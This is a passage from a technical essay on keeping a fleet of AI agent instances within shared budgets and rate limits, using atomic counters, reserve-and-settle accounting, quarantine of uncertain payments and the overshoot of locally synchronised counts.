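This is safe because the amount is already in the total when the action starts, so every other instance's test includes it. Charging after the action would bring back the race. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes this arrangement for three subagents that call a live model. Each subagent takes the lock, sets aside an estimated amount, releases the lock and calls the model. It then takes the lock again to return any unused amount.

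The counter may read too high between the first and last steps, and a crash can leave it that way. Shivakumar and colleagues accept this and never return quota after a failed call. Other systems treat the amount as a reservation and settle it later, which requires separate rules. Peng and Wu's strict guarantee covers only the database, because a bank's system can't join a PostgreSQL transaction. They leave a protocol for outside services to future work.

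Network distance can keep the counter locked for longer. Suppose a gateway in Frankfurt uses a database in Virginia and sends the read, the update and the final commit as separate messages. The row stays locked for at least two round trips, or 130 milliseconds, which limits the fleet to fewer than eight payments a second. If the gateway sends one conditional update instead, the row stays locked only while the database executes it. The gateway still waits 65 milliseconds for the answer, but other instances can use the counter in the meantime.

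### How many updates a counter can handle

In the *Benchmarks* for throttled-py, a Python rate-limiting library, one thread made about 16,200 simple Redis checks a second, and each took 0.06 milliseconds. Sixteen threads together made about 15,800 a second, and each check took 1.0 millisecond, so the extra threads lengthened the wait without adding throughput. Redis and the client ran on the same computer, and the Python program may have been the bottleneck, so Redis itself could probably do more.

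DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, has a lower limit. AWS's *Best practices for designing and using partition keys effectively in DynamoDB* gives a maximum of 1,000 small writes a second for each partition, or section of a table. According to an answer to *Maximum throughput for incrementing an atomic counter in DynamoDB*, a question on Amazon's support forum AWS re:Post, a single heavily used item has the same limit. Adding capacity to the rest of the table doesn't speed up one counter.

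Even a capacity of 1,000 updates a second is high for an agent fleet. If 200 instances each start a model call every five seconds, the counter receives 40 requests a second, which is 4% of its capacity. If all 200 looped as fast as the agent in the Mandiant case, they would make about 830 calls a second, still within the counter's capacity.

Waiting times do rise sharply near the ceiling. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ a second and each takes *t* seconds, the average wait in the queue is

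*W* = ρ*t* / (2(1 − ρ)), with ρ = λ*t*.

For *t* = 1 millisecond, the average wait is 0.02 milliseconds at 40 requests a second, 4.5 milliseconds at 900, and about 50 milliseconds at 990. The formula doesn't cover simultaneous requests. If all 200 instances send one at once, the last waits about 200 milliseconds.

In some databases, *t* itself grows with the queue. In *TXSQL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested MySQL, a widely used database, with many clients updating one row, and it performed worse with 1,024 clients than with one. MySQL searches for deadlocks (transactions that each wait for the other) whenever a transaction has to wait, and a longer queue takes longer to search. In a production test on Tencent's cloud, one busy row reduced throughput even though the processors were mostly idle. A gateway avoids most of this slowdown if it holds the queue itself and sends updates to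 MySQL through a few connections.

Replication also prolongs the lock. To survive the loss of a machine, a database can delay each commit until a copy on another machine has received the update. If the copy is in the same region, this may add about a millisecond. If the database in Virginia waits for a copy in Frankfurt, the counter can be updated only about 15 times a second.

Handling updates in groups raises these ceilings without making the count less exact. Wang and colleagues let the next update of a busy row start before the previous one commits, and lock the row once per group. With synchronous replication, throughput rose by a factor of up to 22.3. But if one update in the group fails, the database must undo every later update that built on it. A gateway can get a similar benefit more simply by collecting requests for a few milliseconds and checking their combined amount against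 the remaining budget in one update. If the total doesn't fit, it checks the requests one by one.

The stored data should stay small as well. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates for websites, used to run its rate limits from database tables. According to its *Scaling rate limits* (2025), the indexes often grew larger than the tables, and its engineers moved the counting to Redis. Checking a fleet's daily dollar limit requires only one stored number, and the company can keep the detailed history elsewhere.

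### The wait for each check

Kalyanasundaram and colleagues measured how much time a central check adds to requests for a small web shop, with all machines in one Google Cloud region. The five counting methods added 1.0 to 7.4 milliseconds with Redis and 7.5 to 9.0 milliseconds with MySQL. Requests took about 265 milliseconds without a limit, so the check added at most 3.4%.

Model calls take longer than those requests. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, an answer of 300 tokens takes three seconds. A check within the region adds between 0.03% and 0.3% to that time, and a check from Frankfurt to Virginia adds at least 65 milliseconds, or about 2%. Over a task of 50 model calls, the checks to Virginia add about three seconds to two and a half minutes. Few users would notice the delay, and the company gets an exact count.

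Engineers of large web services have good reasons to avoid such a check. *Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) reports that Uber's services exchange hundreds of millions of requests a second. Uber's engineers estimated that a central count would need hundreds of Redis clusters, and they rejected the delay it would add. Many of the requests take only a few milliseconds, so a network trip to Redis would be a large part of the total time. When one major service replaced its Redis limiter with local decisions, the share of requests taking more than five milliseconds fell from about half to 14%. However, the new limiter reacts to a surge two or three seconds late.

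That delay is acceptable at Uber because the limits protect services from overload, and a healthy service can absorb a short excess. Guan likewise accepts brief inaccuracy in web rate limits to keep the service available. A fleet's payments, emails and model calls, by contrast, are slow or rare enough to check centrally, and an extra payment isn't undone when the surge ends.

The limit also keeps the number of approved actions small. At $0.30 a call, a daily budget of $10,000 allows about 33,000 model calls, or one every 2.6 seconds on average. A daily limit of 5,000 emails allows one every 17 seconds. Refused requests can be more frequent, but the gateway needn't check all of them centrally. If $30 remains and the counter can't fall before midnight, each gateway machine can refuse any request above $30 without checking the counter again. This shortcut fails if the gateway returns unused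 money to the budget, because a request that was too large earlier may then fit.

### Where the objection still holds

Database reads can be as fast as Uber's requests. An instance might write a script that reads 20,000 customer records one at a time, at one millisecond each. Without limit checks, the script takes 20 seconds. With a three-millisecond check before each read, it takes 80 seconds, and with a 65-millisecond check across the Atlantic, it takes 22 minutes. If 200 instances run such scripts at full speed, they make 200,000 reads a second, far more than the counters in the throttled-py benchmark or DynamoDB can handle.

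The company can often make fewer checks and still keep the count exact. A query that returns 500 records needs one update rather than 500. If the limit is on distinct records, a record that the fleet has already counted stays counted until midnight, so each gateway machine can keep a local list of counted records and let instances reread them without a central check. With ten gateway machines and a daily limit of 20,000 records, the allowed reads need at most 200,000 central checks a day, however often instances reread the same records.

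These savings don't help when every event must be counted and the events are fast and numerous, as with a limit on total rows read or on calls to a service that answers in a millisecond. In those cases, the gateway machines have to either count locally and accept some error or receive part of the budget in advance. Even when a central counter is fast enough, it works only while the gateway can reach it.

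## Reserving budget before an action and settling it afterwards

The exact cost of a model call is known only when the call ends, but the gateway can still enforce a hard limit by reserving the most the call could cost beforehand and correcting the count afterwards.

### One paid call from estimate to settlement

Take a request with 20,000 input tokens, again at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The gateway handles it in five steps:

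1. It works out the maximum cost. With an output limit of 8,000 tokens, that is $0.30.
2. It reserves $0.30 in one atomic step, provided that the budget has room.
3. It sends the request.
4. It reads the token counts that the provider returns with the answer. Suppose the model wrote 1,200 tokens, so the call cost $0.13.
5. It settles the call. A second atomic step removes the $0.30 reservation and adds $0.13 to the recorded spending, which frees the other $0.17.

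The shared counter now holds two numbers, the settled spending *S* and the sum of all open reservations *R*. Under a limit *L*, a request with maximum cost *m* passes only if

*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *L*.

As long as no action uses more than its reservation, the fleet stays within *L* even if every open action uses the full amount reserved. Settlement preserves this guarantee because it replaces each reservation with the amount actually used, which is no larger.

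Suppose three subagents, A, B and C, share a budget of $0.70 and each want to make a call of this kind at about the same time. Their answers will be 1,200, 6,000 and 400 tokens long, but nobody knows these lengths yet.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |
| A reserves $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| B reserves $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| C asks for $0.30 and has to wait | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
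| A settles at $0.13 | $0.13 | $0.30 | $0.27 |
| B settles at $0.25 | $0.38 | $0.00 | $0.32 |
| C reserves $0.30 | $0.38 | $0.30 | $0.02 |
| C settles at $0.11 | $0.49 | $0.00 | $0.21 |

All three calls run, and together they cost $0.49. C had to wait because the three calls could have cost $0.90.

The gateway should tell C to try again later rather than say that the budget is gone. Settled spending doesn't fall during the day, so a request can't fit before midnight if *S* + *m* > *L*. If *S* + *m* ≤ *L*, the request may fit once other calls have settled.

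Zhang's Agent libOS, the runtime that treats agents as operating-system processes, follows the same cycle. Before each model call, it reserves one call and the maximum number of input and output tokens. It also has a lighter check of whether an action would fit the budget, which reserves nothing. This check can keep an agent from starting an action that would exceed the budget, but it can't protect a shared limit, because two agents can both pass it before either has spent anything.

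### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets*, by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, collects public evidence of what happens when agent software lacks a reserve-and-settle cycle or implements it incorrectly. It lists 63 confirmed overruns in 21 software projects between 2023 and April 2026. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

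Khan started from agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered some cost or token limit or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

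A second person independently labelled the reports as fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' statements or feature requests, and agreed with the first label 89% of the time. Most doubt was about whether a report was an unfixed fault or a feature request, so the figure of 63 depends partly on where one draws that line.

Khan also sorted the 110 rows by main cause:

| Main cause | Rows |
|---|---|
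| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growth of the text sent with each call | 13 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to parallel agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Only 11 of the 110 rows concern delegation to parallel agents, while 27 concern retry loops, which a cap on a single agent can often stop. These counts are rough, because the two readers agreed only moderately on causes, but they suggest that the catalogue is better evidence for spending limits in general than for fleet-wide ones. The catalogue may understate the problems of large fleets, because it covers open-source projects and leaves out closed platforms and companies' internal incident reports.

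The catalogue shows that overruns recur across separate projects, but not how often they happen. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported overruns, and nobody counted the users who had no trouble. Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the selection, but the count doesn't reflect what share of each project's users had overruns. Only one person classified those reports. The yearly number of rows in the catalogue rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users grew too.

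Khan found no case in which software stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence about the software, because users seldom file fault reports when a limit works.

### Three subagents with and without a lock

To reproduce the delegation fault, Khan let three subagents call Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, at the same time. The subagents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated to cost at most 31 units and actually cost 23.

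The careless version had a check-then-act race. In each of 30 runs, all three subagents passed the check and together spent 69 units. Khan compared it with three disciplined versions, one of which ran with two different budgets:

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
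| Lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The Rust version with a lock spent only 1 unit because it used a much shorter prompt.

The disciplined versions stayed within budget partly by refusing work that would have fitted. Two calls use 46 of the 60 units, but their reservations total 62, so the lock let only one subagent through. If a refused subagent had asked again after the first call settled, 37 units would have been free, enough for it to run. Splitting the budget gave each subagent 20 units, too little for any reservation.

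The 30 repetitions add little, because Khan ran the model at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly identical each time. They show that the fault occurs under these conditions, but not how often it would occur in a real fleet. In a separate test of the budget library, Khan varied the temperature over 160 runs. No run exceeded its budget, and the library never wrongly refused a call.

Using a lock matters more than the choice of language. Khan's library represents a budget as a Rust value that can have only one owner, so the compiler rejects a program that copies the budget or spends it twice. Three Rust translations of the careless version all failed to compile. A Python programmer can get the same protection from a lock but has to remember to use it. Neither the compiler nor a lock inside one program protects a budget that several machines share.

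Khan also gave a single agent a retry-loop task and a budget of two cents under five existing set-ups, and all five exceeded the budget in 30 of 30 runs. Three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen with their built-in limits) counted steps or turns, which are a poor measure of dollars spent. LangGraph with a cost-tracking add-on and the LiteLLM gateway counted dollars, but only after each call, so the call that crossed the limit had already run. Khan's library, which reserves budget before each call, refused that call in every run.

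### The price of caution

By default, Khan's library reserves four to six times the true cost of a call. Over 5,190 recorded calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations pulls up the mean. The library reserves too much partly because it uses the length of the request in bytes as an upper bound on input tokens, although a token of English text usually covers several bytes. For Anthropic's models, it then doubles this estimate because the provider may add text of its own, for example when it expands tool descriptions. The library also has to assume that every answer will reach the output limit.

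An adaptive estimator lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the true cost without slowing the calls. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer brings the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the true cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or 31% to 58% for a call that takes three seconds. A counter check within one region adds only a few milliseconds, so a precise estimate can add far more delay than an exact counter.

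With a small budget, large reservations can block a lot of work. In one of Khan's tests, an agent built with the Rig framework had 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05. It completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, leaving $0.0096. The library refused the other 18 because an average call reserved about $0.010, 5.6 times its actual cost of about $0.0018. The unspent money was nearly a fifth of the budget, enough for about five more calls.

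A large fleet loses much less, because only calls in progress hold reservations. If *n* calls are in progress, with maximum cost *m* and true cost *c*, the excess they hold is

*n* × (*m* − *c*).

Suppose 200 instances each have a call in progress that reserves $0.60 but costs $0.10. Together they reserve $120, of which $100 will return to the budget. This $100 excess is 1% of a $10,000 limit, so refusals begin only when the budget is almost used up. The excess matters more when actions are large or stay open for a long time. An ordinary purchase has a known price, so its reservation contains no excess.

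### Costs that exceed the reservation

The guarantee fails if a call can cost more than its reservation. Khan reports that this happens with reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. According to *Token Budgets*, providers bill for these hidden tokens, the output limit doesn't cap them, and there can be 5 to 50 times as many of them as visible tokens. With an output limit of 1,000 tokens, the gateway would reserve $0.025 for the answer. If the model also writes 20,000 hidden tokens, the output costs $0.525. The fleet could therefore exceed its budget even if the counter correctly approved the call based on the reserved amount.

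If a provider offers a separate limit on reasoning tokens, the gateway can set it and include it in the reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the true cost on reasoning workloads, so this protection can tie up much more budget than the calls use. An operator should first check whether the provider's ordinary output limit already includes hidden tokens. If it does, the original reservation is large enough.

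Settlement also depends on the provider's usage figures. Khan cites four fault reports from Pydantic's agent library about missing or wrong usage data. He simulated the effect in 1,000 sessions for each level of error. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded their budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. Correcting the counter against the real bill after every third call reduced the number of sessions over budget to 593 and the average overrun to 23%.

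An operator who doesn't trust the figures can leave the whole reservation charged. This is safe if the reservation is a true maximum, but if each reservation were six times the actual cost, the fleet would stop after spending a sixth of its budget.

### A payment with no answer

An action's cost can also be left unknown if a bank's reply gets lost or the gateway crashes while waiting for it. Many programs treat a long silence as a failure and release the reserved money. Zhu and Wang use a short counterexample to show why this is unsafe.

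Suppose a fleet may make two payments of $400 each, and its controller gives one to worker A and one to worker B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A reserves its $400 and sends a payment request. The bank's reply doesn't arrive.
3. After a timeout, the controller declares A dead and returns the $400 to the budget.
4. B spends the returned $400.
5. A's original payment completes.

The fleet has now made three payments and spent $1,200 on an $800 budget. The refund caused the overspending. The division between A and B was correct, and no two requests acted on the same counter reading.

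A longer timeout doesn't solve this. When the timeout ends, the controller can't distinguish a request that never reached the bank and never will from one where the bank has made the payment, or is about to, and its reply is late. A refund is correct in the first case but leads to overspending in the second. Waiting an hour instead of a minute makes the second case less likely, which may be good enough for a soft limit. But if a message can take arbitrarily long, no timeout rules out the second case.

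The company could cancel the third payment later, but cancellation may fail or cost money, and some actions, such as emailing customer data, can't be undone.

### What idempotency keys fix

The stable key that lets a gateway recognise a repeated email is called an idempotency key. It also helps when a bank's reply to a payment request gets lost. If the bank stores the key with the result, the gateway can send the request again with the same key, and the bank either makes the payment for the first time or returns the stored result. The customer pays once, and the gateway usually receives the result.

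An idempotency key only stops the same payment from happening twice, though, so it doesn't prevent the overspending in the counterexample, where two different payments use the same money. B's second payment is new and has its own key, so the bank has no reason to reject it.

They also fail if the systems use different rules to identify repeated requests. If the budget software gives a retry a new number while the bank compares only its own keys, the two records no longer match. Zhu and Wang therefore derive each key from the reservation, action and recipient. The gateway must also reject any request that reuses a key with different details.

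A refund may not be safe even if the bank says it has never received the key, because the original request may still be on its way. The bank first has to install a fence, a permanent block on new requests under the old authorisation. The gateway can return the money only after the bank certifies that it did not accept this request before the fence and never will. Without a fence, the gateway can safely retry the payment but can't be sure that the payment is cancelled.

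### A place for every dollar

Zhu and Wang's protocol assigns every unit of the budget to exactly one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

For a $10,000 budget, the position at one moment might be:

| Place | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Free for new actions | $5,200 |
| In transit | Moving from one holder to another, so neither can spend it | $500 |
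| Reserved | Set aside for an action that the gateway can't have sent yet | $300 |
| Quarantined | Set aside for an action that may have happened | $400 |
| Committed | Spent, with a receipt | $3,500 |
| Forfeited | Given up because the outcome may never be known | $100 |
| Issued | The whole budget | $10,000 |

When it is uncertain whether an action happened, its money stays in quarantine and still counts against the budget. Money can leave quarantine in only three ways. A valid receipt moves the true cost to "committed" and the rest to "available". A certificate that the action did not happen and can't happen returns the whole amount. An administrator can also give up on finding out, which moves the amount to "forfeited" permanently, even if a receipt arrives later. A timeout, a crashed process or an expired permission does not release the money.

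The difference between "reserved" and "quarantined" matters after a crash. The gateway first saves the reservation and the outgoing request together, and marks the request as not ready to send. In a second database transaction, it moves the money to quarantine and marks the request as ready. It sends the request only after that second transaction. If the gateway crashes between the two transactions, it can safely return the money when it restarts, because it can't have sent the request. If it crashes after the second, it has to treat the action as uncertain, even if it never sent the request. The opposite order would briefly allow a payment to happen with no money charged for it.

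The gateway applies each receipt only once. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an action reserves $10.00 and three calls, and the receipt shows $7.30 and one call. The gateway returns $2.70 and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, nothing changes. If a second receipt shows $8.20, the gateway rejects it and someone has to investigate.

A ledger can satisfy the equation while real payments go unrecorded, so the protocol needs a second condition. Every real action must match exactly one operation in the ledger, and its cost must not exceed the reservation. With both conditions,

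known costs + maximum cost of uncertain actions ≤ committed + quarantined + forfeited ≤ issued.

Zhang's runtime follows almost the same rule. It releases a reservation only if it can establish that the action never started. If the outcome stays unknown and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

The rule protects the limit but reduces the usable budget. One unresolved $400 payment makes 4% of a $10,000 budget unavailable, possibly permanently. A faulty or hostile agent could also block the rest of the fleet by starting many actions that never resolve. Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much each worker can reserve and having humans review large or old quarantined amounts.

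### How far the proofs and tests reach

Zhu and Wang proved by hand that their abstract protocol stays within the budget after every step, including crashes, lost replies and late payments. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. Their main model, with two units of budget and two actors, had 16,592 distinct states and no violations. A second program, written in another language, found the same number of states. When they changed the model to refund on timeout, both programs soon found the overspending. A separate model of delegation had only 21 states and no violations.

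The crash tests ran the budget ledger and the gateway as two processes, each with its own database, through ten scenarios. They killed a process nine times in total, just before or after an important write. A separate checker examined 313 log records and found no violation. It did detect the fault in a version that refunded on timeout.

These tests cover a small part of what a company would run. They involved no language model, bank or outside provider, and the prototype did not implement transfers of budget between databases. Both model-checking programs encode the same rules, so they could share a mistake. The test code isn't public, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests. The researchers also work for a company that develops agent-governance technology.

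The proof also depends on conditions that many services may not meet. Every action has to pass through the gateway, and the databases must not lose committed data. The receiver has to enforce the maximum charge, recognise repeated keys, respect the fence and issue accurate receipts. If a mail server issues receipts but can't look up an old request, a lost receipt may leave the reserved amount in quarantine forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, a balanced ledger doesn't prove what the fleet spent.

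## Counting locally and synchronising later

The gateway has to update the shared counter twice for each action, once to reserve and once to settle, which is too much for events as fast and numerous as database reads. Engineers often let each gateway machine keep its own count of these events and exchange counts with the others at intervals. The fleet can then exceed its limit by an amount that depends mainly on how fast it is acting and the time between exchanges.

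### Approving actions from an old total

If the machines never exchange counts, each one enforces the whole limit separately. LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis*, part of the manual for a widely used model gateway, gives an example in which a limit of 100 requests a minute across four worker processes lets through 400.

API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances*, a guide to a commercial gateway, describes the usual remedy. Several machines share one limit and one Redis store, and each machine repeats a short cycle:

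1. It adds its newly approved actions to the shared total in one atomic step, and Redis returns how much of the limit remains.
2. It keeps that remainder in its own memory.
3. It approves further actions as long as the remainder, minus everything it has approved since the exchange, is above zero.
4. After *s* seconds, the sync interval, it starts again.

Most actions never wait for the network, and unless a machine crashes before reporting, every approved action reaches the shared total. But each machine calculates its remaining budget without counting actions the others have approved since their last reports. In a simple test from API7's newer version of the guide, an engineer sets a limit of one request per five seconds and a sync interval of one second, then sends one request to machine A and another to machine B immediately afterwards. Usually both go through, but B rejects a request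 sent two seconds later.

Counting locally can greatly reduce the number of updates to the shared store. DeDeo tested this design at Salesforce with three machines and 1,000 calls a second from 25 customers (*Coordinated Rate Limiting in Microservices*). Each machine synchronised once a second for each customer, so the shared Redis store received 75 updates a second instead of 1,000. The limiter added at most one millisecond to 95% of calls, whereas 95% of Redis updates took up to 15.7 milliseconds.

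### The size of the overshoot

API7 also ran load tests with two machines, each receiving 400 requests a second. The shared limit was 500 requests a second and the sync interval was 0.2 seconds, so each machine could approve 80 requests between exchanges. Suppose that machine A always reports just before machine B. The end of each one-second period then looks like this:

| Time | Event | Approved so far |
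|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | A has reported 240 requests and B, so far, 160. A's remainder is 100. | 480 |
| Just after | B's reports now also come to 240. B's remainder is 20. | 480 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 s | A approves 80 more. B approves 20 and stops. | 580 |
| 0.8 s | A's reports come to 320 and B's to 240, which is over 500. A stops. | 580 |

The machines approve 580 requests, 80 more than the limit. API7 measured about 579 in every period of a 30-second test.

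A machine's count of its own actions is always current, so the error comes only from the other *N* − 1 machines. If each machine approves *r* actions a second, it approves *r* × *s* between two reports. Under steady, evenly spread traffic, the overshoot is therefore about

(*N* − 1) × *r* × *s*,

which is 1 × 400 × 0.2 = 80 in API7's test. The size of the limit doesn't appear in the formula. When API7 changed the limit to 1,000 requests per ten seconds, the machines approved 1,085 to 1,087. That is almost the same excess in requests, but only 8.5% of the limit instead of 16%.

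Now suppose that the 200 instances count their own emails against the fleet's limit of 5,000 a day, exchange counts every five seconds and each send one email a second. The overshoot is

199 × 1 × 5 = 995 emails,

or about 20% of the limit. Sending the same traffic through ten gateway machines hardly helps. Each machine then handles 20 emails a second, and the formula gives 9 × 20 × 5 = 900. With more than a few machines, the overshoot is close to everything the fleet sends in one sync interval. An interval of 0.1 seconds would reduce it to about 20 emails.

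The number of extra emails depends on how fast the fleet is sending when it reaches the limit. If the fleet spread its 5,000 emails evenly over the day, it would send one every 17 seconds, and the formula gives less than one extra email. At 200 a second, the fleet uses the whole day's allowance in 25 seconds, and a five-second interval is a fifth of that time.

Local counting is a poor trade-off for these emails. An exact counter would handle 200 updates a second, well within the capacities measured earlier, while 200 instances reporting every five seconds would still send 40 reports a second. The trade-off is much better for fast database reads. If ten gateway machines each handle 20,000 reads a second and exchange counts every 0.1 seconds, they send 100 reports a second instead of 200,000 checks. The overshoot is about 18,000 reads, or 0.09% of a daily limit of 20 million.

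The formula is an estimate for smooth traffic, and the excess can be larger in real traffic. In a test described in LiteLLM's notes for version 1.68.0, three machines synchronised every 0.01 seconds under a load of 100 requests a second. At most 10 requests over the limit got through, compared with 189 under the previous design. The formula predicts no more than two, even if each machine received the full 100 requests a second. Uneven arrivals and slow synchronisation could explain the difference. In version 1.72.2, LiteLLM added an optional limiter that uses an atomic script to check Redis as part of the request, and reported no excess.

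A company that wants a guarantee needs a wider margin than the formula gives. One machine's last report can be almost *s* seconds old when a second machine reads the total, and almost 2*s* seconds old by the second machine's next exchange. If no machine can approve more than *r* actions a second and every exchange happens on time, the overshoot can't exceed 2 × (*N* − 1) × *r* × *s*. For the email fleet this is 1,990, so the instances would have to stop at a count of 3,010 to be sure of staying within 5,000.

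Without a cap on each machine's pace, the worst case comes at the start of a fresh period, when every machine has the full limit as its remainder. If a burst reaches all the machines before their first exchange, each can approve the whole limit, for a total of

*N* × limit.

API7 advises its customers to plan for that figure. The email fleet can't reach it at one email a second, because each instance would have to send 5,000 emails in five seconds. A payment fleet can reach it with a few requests. If each of ten gateway machines receives a single $10,000 payment request just after midnight, the fleet spends $100,000. Such coincidences are more likely when bursts have a common cause than when traffic is independent.

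### How Databricks and Unkey use local counts

Databricks, a data and AI company, chose speed over exactness when it rebuilt its rate limiter. Its engineer Suyog Soti published the design in September 2025 in *High Performance Ratelimiting at Databricks*. The software design newsletter ByteByteGo explains it step by step in *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*.

In Databricks' old design, a gateway queried a rate-limit service for each request, and the service queried Redis. The slowest 1% of network trips between services took 10 to 20 milliseconds or more in one cloud. After Databricks began serving AI models in real time, a single customer could send far more traffic than the system could handle.

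In the new design, the machine that receives a request allows it unless it already has an instruction to refuse. It counts what it allows and refuses, and a background process reports the counts about every 100 milliseconds. The rate-limit service replies with a list of exceeded limits, the fraction of requests to refuse for each and the time at which the refusals should end. Suppose a customer with a limit of 1,000 requests a second sent 1,250 in the last second. The machines then refuse

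(1,250 − 1,000) / 1,250 = 20%

of that customer's next requests. This works if the next second resembles the last one. For sudden spikes, each machine also has a local limiter that can refuse requests without waiting for instructions.

Databricks rejected the idea of handing out blocks of capacity in advance because of complications when a machine starts up or a block expires or runs out. It also considered checking only a sample of requests, but that doesn't work for small limits. With batch reports, the delay for the slowest rate-limit checks fell roughly tenfold. The engineers aimed to keep the overshoot within about 5%, which the services behind the limiter can tolerate.

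Parts of this design would be risky for a daily budget. The service keeps its counts only in memory, so a restart can erase them. A per-second limit would lose at most a second of history, but a daily budget could lose the record of everything spent since midnight. Another risk comes from the software that assigns each count to a server. Adya, Meek and colleagues explain in *Open Sourcing Dicer* that they put availability and fast recovery ahead of strict ownership, so servers can briefly have different information about which of them holds a count. During that time, two servers could each record part of the fleet's spending.

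Unkey, which sells rate limiting as a service, keeps counts at three levels. A server process first decides whether to allow a request using the counts in its own memory. Processes in the same region then combine their counts in a regional Redis store, and regions exchange counts through a shared MySQL database. After Unkey refuses a request, for a while it reads the regional store before each further decision on that limit.

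Unkey's *Global counters* describes how the regions avoid counting requests twice. Each region writes only its own entry, and the database keeps the larger of the old and new values. If region A has approved 8 requests and region B has approved 5, the total is 13, even if A's report arrives twice or an older one arrives late. A region adds the others' counts to its own when deciding whether to approve a request, but it never publishes the sum, because if A published 13, B would count its own 5 requests again.

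According to Unkey's design document, each region writes its own counts and reads the other regions' counts about every ten seconds. A count can therefore take 20 seconds or slightly more to reach another region. To reduce writes, a region doesn't publish a customer's count until it reaches half of the limit. Unkey's engineers calculate that a customer who spreads traffic evenly over ten regions could use almost five times the limit without any region publishing a count. They accept this because most customers don't spread their traffic that way, and only about 5% of active limits had traffic in more than one region.

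A company that deliberately runs its fleet in ten regions could easily be the exception. With a limit of 5,000 emails a day, each region could send 2,499 before publishing anything, for a total of 24,990. Unkey's *How rate limiting works* says rate limiting is "not a financial ledger".

### Repaying the excess in the next period

In API7's tests, the overshoot came back in every period because the counter restarted at zero. A sliding window avoids this by carrying part of the old count forward. Unkey estimates current use as

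current period + previous period × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the fraction of the current period that has passed. Suppose the email fleet sent 5,995 emails on Monday. At 6 a.m. on Tuesday, *e* is 0.25, so Monday still contributes about 4,496 emails and the fleet can send 504. Had it stopped at 5,000 on Monday, it could send 1,250.

API7 repeated its ten-second test with a sliding window. The machines approved 1,082 requests in the first period, 1,004 in the second and 980 in the third. Over the whole 90-second run, the total was only 0.2% above the limit. With the one-second limit, the machines approved about 445 requests instead of 500. A sliding window frees budget continuously, but a machine can use it only after its next exchange. These exchanges were 0.2 seconds apart, a fifth of the period. API7 recommends an interval of at most about 5% of the period.

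Databricks gets a similar effect with a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a steady rate and shrinks with each request. Its bucket can go below zero. A bucket that allows 5,000 emails a day refills by about 208 an hour, so going 995 over would block further emails for almost five hours.

This repairs most of the damage when a limit protects a server from overload, because the lighter traffic afterwards lets its queue drain. But sending fewer emails on Tuesday doesn't recall the 995 extra ones already in people's inboxes. It may also cause harm, because the gateway now refuses legitimate emails on Tuesday to make up for Monday's excess. Likewise, if a manager authorised $10,000 for Monday and the fleet spent $12,000, spending less on Tuesday doesn't recover the extra $2,000.

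Repayment can work for money if the company cares about average spending, as with an advertising budget it reviews monthly. ByteByteGo concludes that a system needs a different design from Databricks' when each extra request costs money or breaks a contract.

### Reporting more often near the limit

With a fixed sync interval, most reports are unnecessary. Ten machines that report every five seconds send 172,800 reports a day, nearly all of them while the total is far below the limit. Yet five seconds may be too long when the limit is close. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, studied how few messages are needed to guarantee that a warning never comes too late. In their problem, *k* sites each count events, and a coordinator must raise an alarm by the time the total reaches a threshold τ, but not while the total is still at or below (1 − ε)τ,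 where ε is the permitted error, for example 1%.

Suppose ten gateway machines handle model calls under a daily limit of $10,000. The fleet can't reach the limit unless at least one machine spends $1,000, so none needs to report until then. *Distributed Functional Monitoring*, a lecture by McGregor (2012), describes a simple method in which the first machine to reach $1,000 reports it. The coordinator subtracts that amount from the budget and gives every machine a new threshold, a tenth of what is left. Each report may reduce the remaining budget by only a tenth, so getting within 1% of the limit can take 44 reports, each followed by ten announcements, or about 480 messages in total.

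Cormode and colleagues reduce this by waiting for several reports before each announcement:

1. In round *j*, a machine sends a short signal each time it has spent another τ/(2^*j* × *k*).
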